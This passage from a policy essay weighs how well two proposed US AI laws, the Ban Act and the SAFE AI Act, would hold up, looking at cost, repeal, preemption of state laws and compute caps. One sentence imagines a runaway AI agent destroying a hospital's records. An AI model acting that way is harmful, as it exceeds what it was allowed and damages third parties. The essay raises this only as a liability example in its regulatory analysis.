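- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and maintain a set level of human oversight.

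The last provision would in effect let CAISI ban AI research that runs without people. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help both proposals. But Cappelletti reports that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and he can veto bills until January 2029.

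### Applying the questions

If everyone obeyed it, the Ban Act would prevent anyone in the United States from building the systems its sponsors fear. The SAFE AI Act might prevent nearly as much or very little, depending on the standards regulators wrote.

**Cost in three years.** The Ban Act would cost developers an enormous amount, much of it on the first day. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human abilities, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the limit would affect developers immediately, and they would fight the law from the start.

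The cost of the SAFE AI Act is harder to predict because regulators would determine most of it later. Tests and incident reports are fairly cheap. A tight bound on growth could cost as much as a compute ceiling, and liability would probably cost more each year as companies gave AI agents more work. Developers might therefore find it cheaper to lobby the regulators for loose standards than to seek repeal.

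Share prices would be an early measure of either cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Reuters that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its 14-day wait and a delay to its next model. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not expect those steps to cost the company much.

The three-year period also includes a presidential election. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month a new president takes office. Companies did not yet have to comply with the AI diffusion rule when a new president took office, and his administration abandoned it. In the 18 months between the Act's passage and its taking effect, frontier training runs would also grow eightfold at the current pace.

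**Who can undo it**

Repealing either act would take both houses of Congress and the president, and normally 60 votes in the Senate. But a president could weaken both acts without any vote. The pause in the Ban Act lasts until the new department is running and has issued its rules, so a president who disliked the pause could appoint someone to issue weak rules quickly. The permanent ban would be safer, although the department would presumably decide which systems counted as superintelligence.

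The SAFE AI Act lets CAISI set bounds on growth but, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, does not require it to. Although only Congress could remove this power, an administration could choose on its own never to use it, so the law might last for decades without ever limiting the speed of AI development.

The Ban Act puts its prohibition, pause and new department in one law, so a single act of Congress could repeal all three. The SAFE AI Act has some protection against this because it leaves state laws alone. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the act "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress repealed it, California's and New York's laws would remain.

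That protection would end if Congress used the same bill to override the state laws, and lawmakers have recently tried to override them. A June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to prevent AI catastrophes, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The bill's latest version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

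**Who loses if it ends.** Cappelletti quotes support for the Ban Act from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But repeal would not cost them any money or take away a right, and their employers would gain from it. The Act's strongest defenders would probably be the staff of the new department, once it existed.

The SAFE AI Act would create better-placed defenders by making developers liable to third parties. A hospital that lost its records to a runaway AI agent would have a claim worth money, and its lawyers and insurers would have reason to protect the law. Congress could still abolish the right to make such claims later. The people with the most reason to object would mostly be those AI had already harmed, so this support might be thin in the early years.

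Neither the Ban Act's summary nor the SAFE sponsors' announcement names a protected source of funding. If Congress refused to fund the department in the Ban Act, the pause would in principle continue, because the condition for ending it could never be met. But the country would lack the body meant to enforce the pause, which could then exist only on paper.

The SAFE AI Act would be much cheaper to run. Assigning 40 government evaluators to each of five companies, at $200,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $40 million a year, though people who can test frontier models may well cost more. Anyone assessing the Act should also check that a late evaluation holds up the release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a different federal framework that let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, since a government could then weaken the limit just by leaving posts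 empty.

The Ban Act's threshold depends on what a system can do, so better training methods would not erode it, but it is vague. It covers AI that people could "easily" modify to match human performance, and someone must decide what counts as a broad range of tasks. Officials who read it strictly might have to ban products that millions of people use. Reading it loosely to avoid that would set a precedent for doing the same when a more dangerous system arrived.

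The SAFE AI Act leaves standards to regulators, who could update them without a new law. Unlike a ceiling, a bound on how fast capability grows eventually permits any level of capability. If regulators halved the rate of growth, developers would take four years to reach a level they would otherwise reach in two. Regulators would need to measure capability well enough to tell the two rates apart, and current tests are imprecise.

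**Proper relaxation.** The Ban Act's pause has a clear condition for ending, but the condition concerns institutions more than safety, so the government could meet it without learning anything new about whether advanced AI is safe. Marcus would end a pause once people had "much better ideas about regulation and alignment", which is closer to the real aim but much harder to verify. The summary lists no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence, so even strong proof of safety would not lift it until Congress changed the law.

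Regulators could loosen the SAFE AI Act's standards at any time. That suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets them relax a limit because companies pressed them to. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge an emergency order at a fast hearing, where the Commerce Secretary had to justify it, and then in court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Regulators could follow a similar procedure when they loosen a standard, with an independent body arguing for keeping it.

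### The case for a strong limit that may not last

Choosing limits by how long they will last can favour the wrong ones. Companies rarely attack a limit that doesn't hinder them, so a weak limit can easily outlast a good one. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A weak limit that cuts this by a tenth for 20 years removes about 4 percentage points of risk in total, while a strong limit that cuts it by nine-tenths but collapses after three years removes about 5.4. If most of the danger falls in the next few years, the strong limit's advantage is even larger.

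In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then have to shift compute from research on new capabilities to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They estimate that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

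The cap would loosen quickly. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capability research before the cap. If its total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity recently did, 15% of the total would equal the amount it originally used for capability research after about a year and a half. The proposal therefore does badly on the sixth question. But Larsen and Dean expect a year's delay to be too short to prevent disaster by itself, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable system such as Plan A, so the cap's short life is not a good reason to reject it.

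A weak law can also hinder a better one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could prevent stronger regulation later, and might make it legally harder than it already is to stop the release of a dangerous model. Similarly, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

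A bad law can do more harm the more durable it is, because the 60 Senate votes needed to repeal a law are also needed to improve it. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, warned Congress against giving up strong state laws in return for weaker federal standards.

Weak laws do not always block stronger ones. New York passed a forest law in 1885 and still adopted a stricter constitutional clause nine years later. A regulator with few powers can gather evidence and train inspectors, and a later legislature can use both. A weak law is most likely to block a stronger one when it prohibits any other law on the same subject.

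A strong limit also helps less than the calculation above implies if it only postpones the danger. If developers build the dangerous kind of system as soon as the limit ends, three years of restraint may change little unless researchers have learned to make it safer in the meantime.

The assessment guards against weak but lasting limits in three ways. It begins with what the limit would prevent, so durability can't make up for preventing nothing. The first question also helps identify limits that burden developers too little. If a limit would not burden them even in three years, it probably won't forbid anything they want to do, and the assessor should explain why it is still worth having. Finally, the assessor should reverse the third question and ask whether the new law would itself remove other limits or block stricter ones. The SAFE AI Act does well here because it leaves states free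 to go further, while the June draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act do badly.

Someone who makes these checks could still choose a strong limit that is unlikely to last, but they would do so knowingly. They could then plan how to use the time gained and what to put in place before it ran out.

The answers also suggest changes to the two proposals. The SAFE AI Act could set a default bound on growth that stayed in force unless regulators published reasons for changing it, so that a limit would remain even if regulators did nothing. Congress could bring that bound into force within a few months instead of after 18. The Ban Act could list the tests that a system must fail in order to count as superintelligence, and state what evidence would lead Congress to reconsider the ban. Developers would resist the changes to the SAFE AI Act because of the added cost. Some supporters of the Ban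 Act would resist including grounds for reconsidering the ban, because they do not want anyone to build superintelligence at all.
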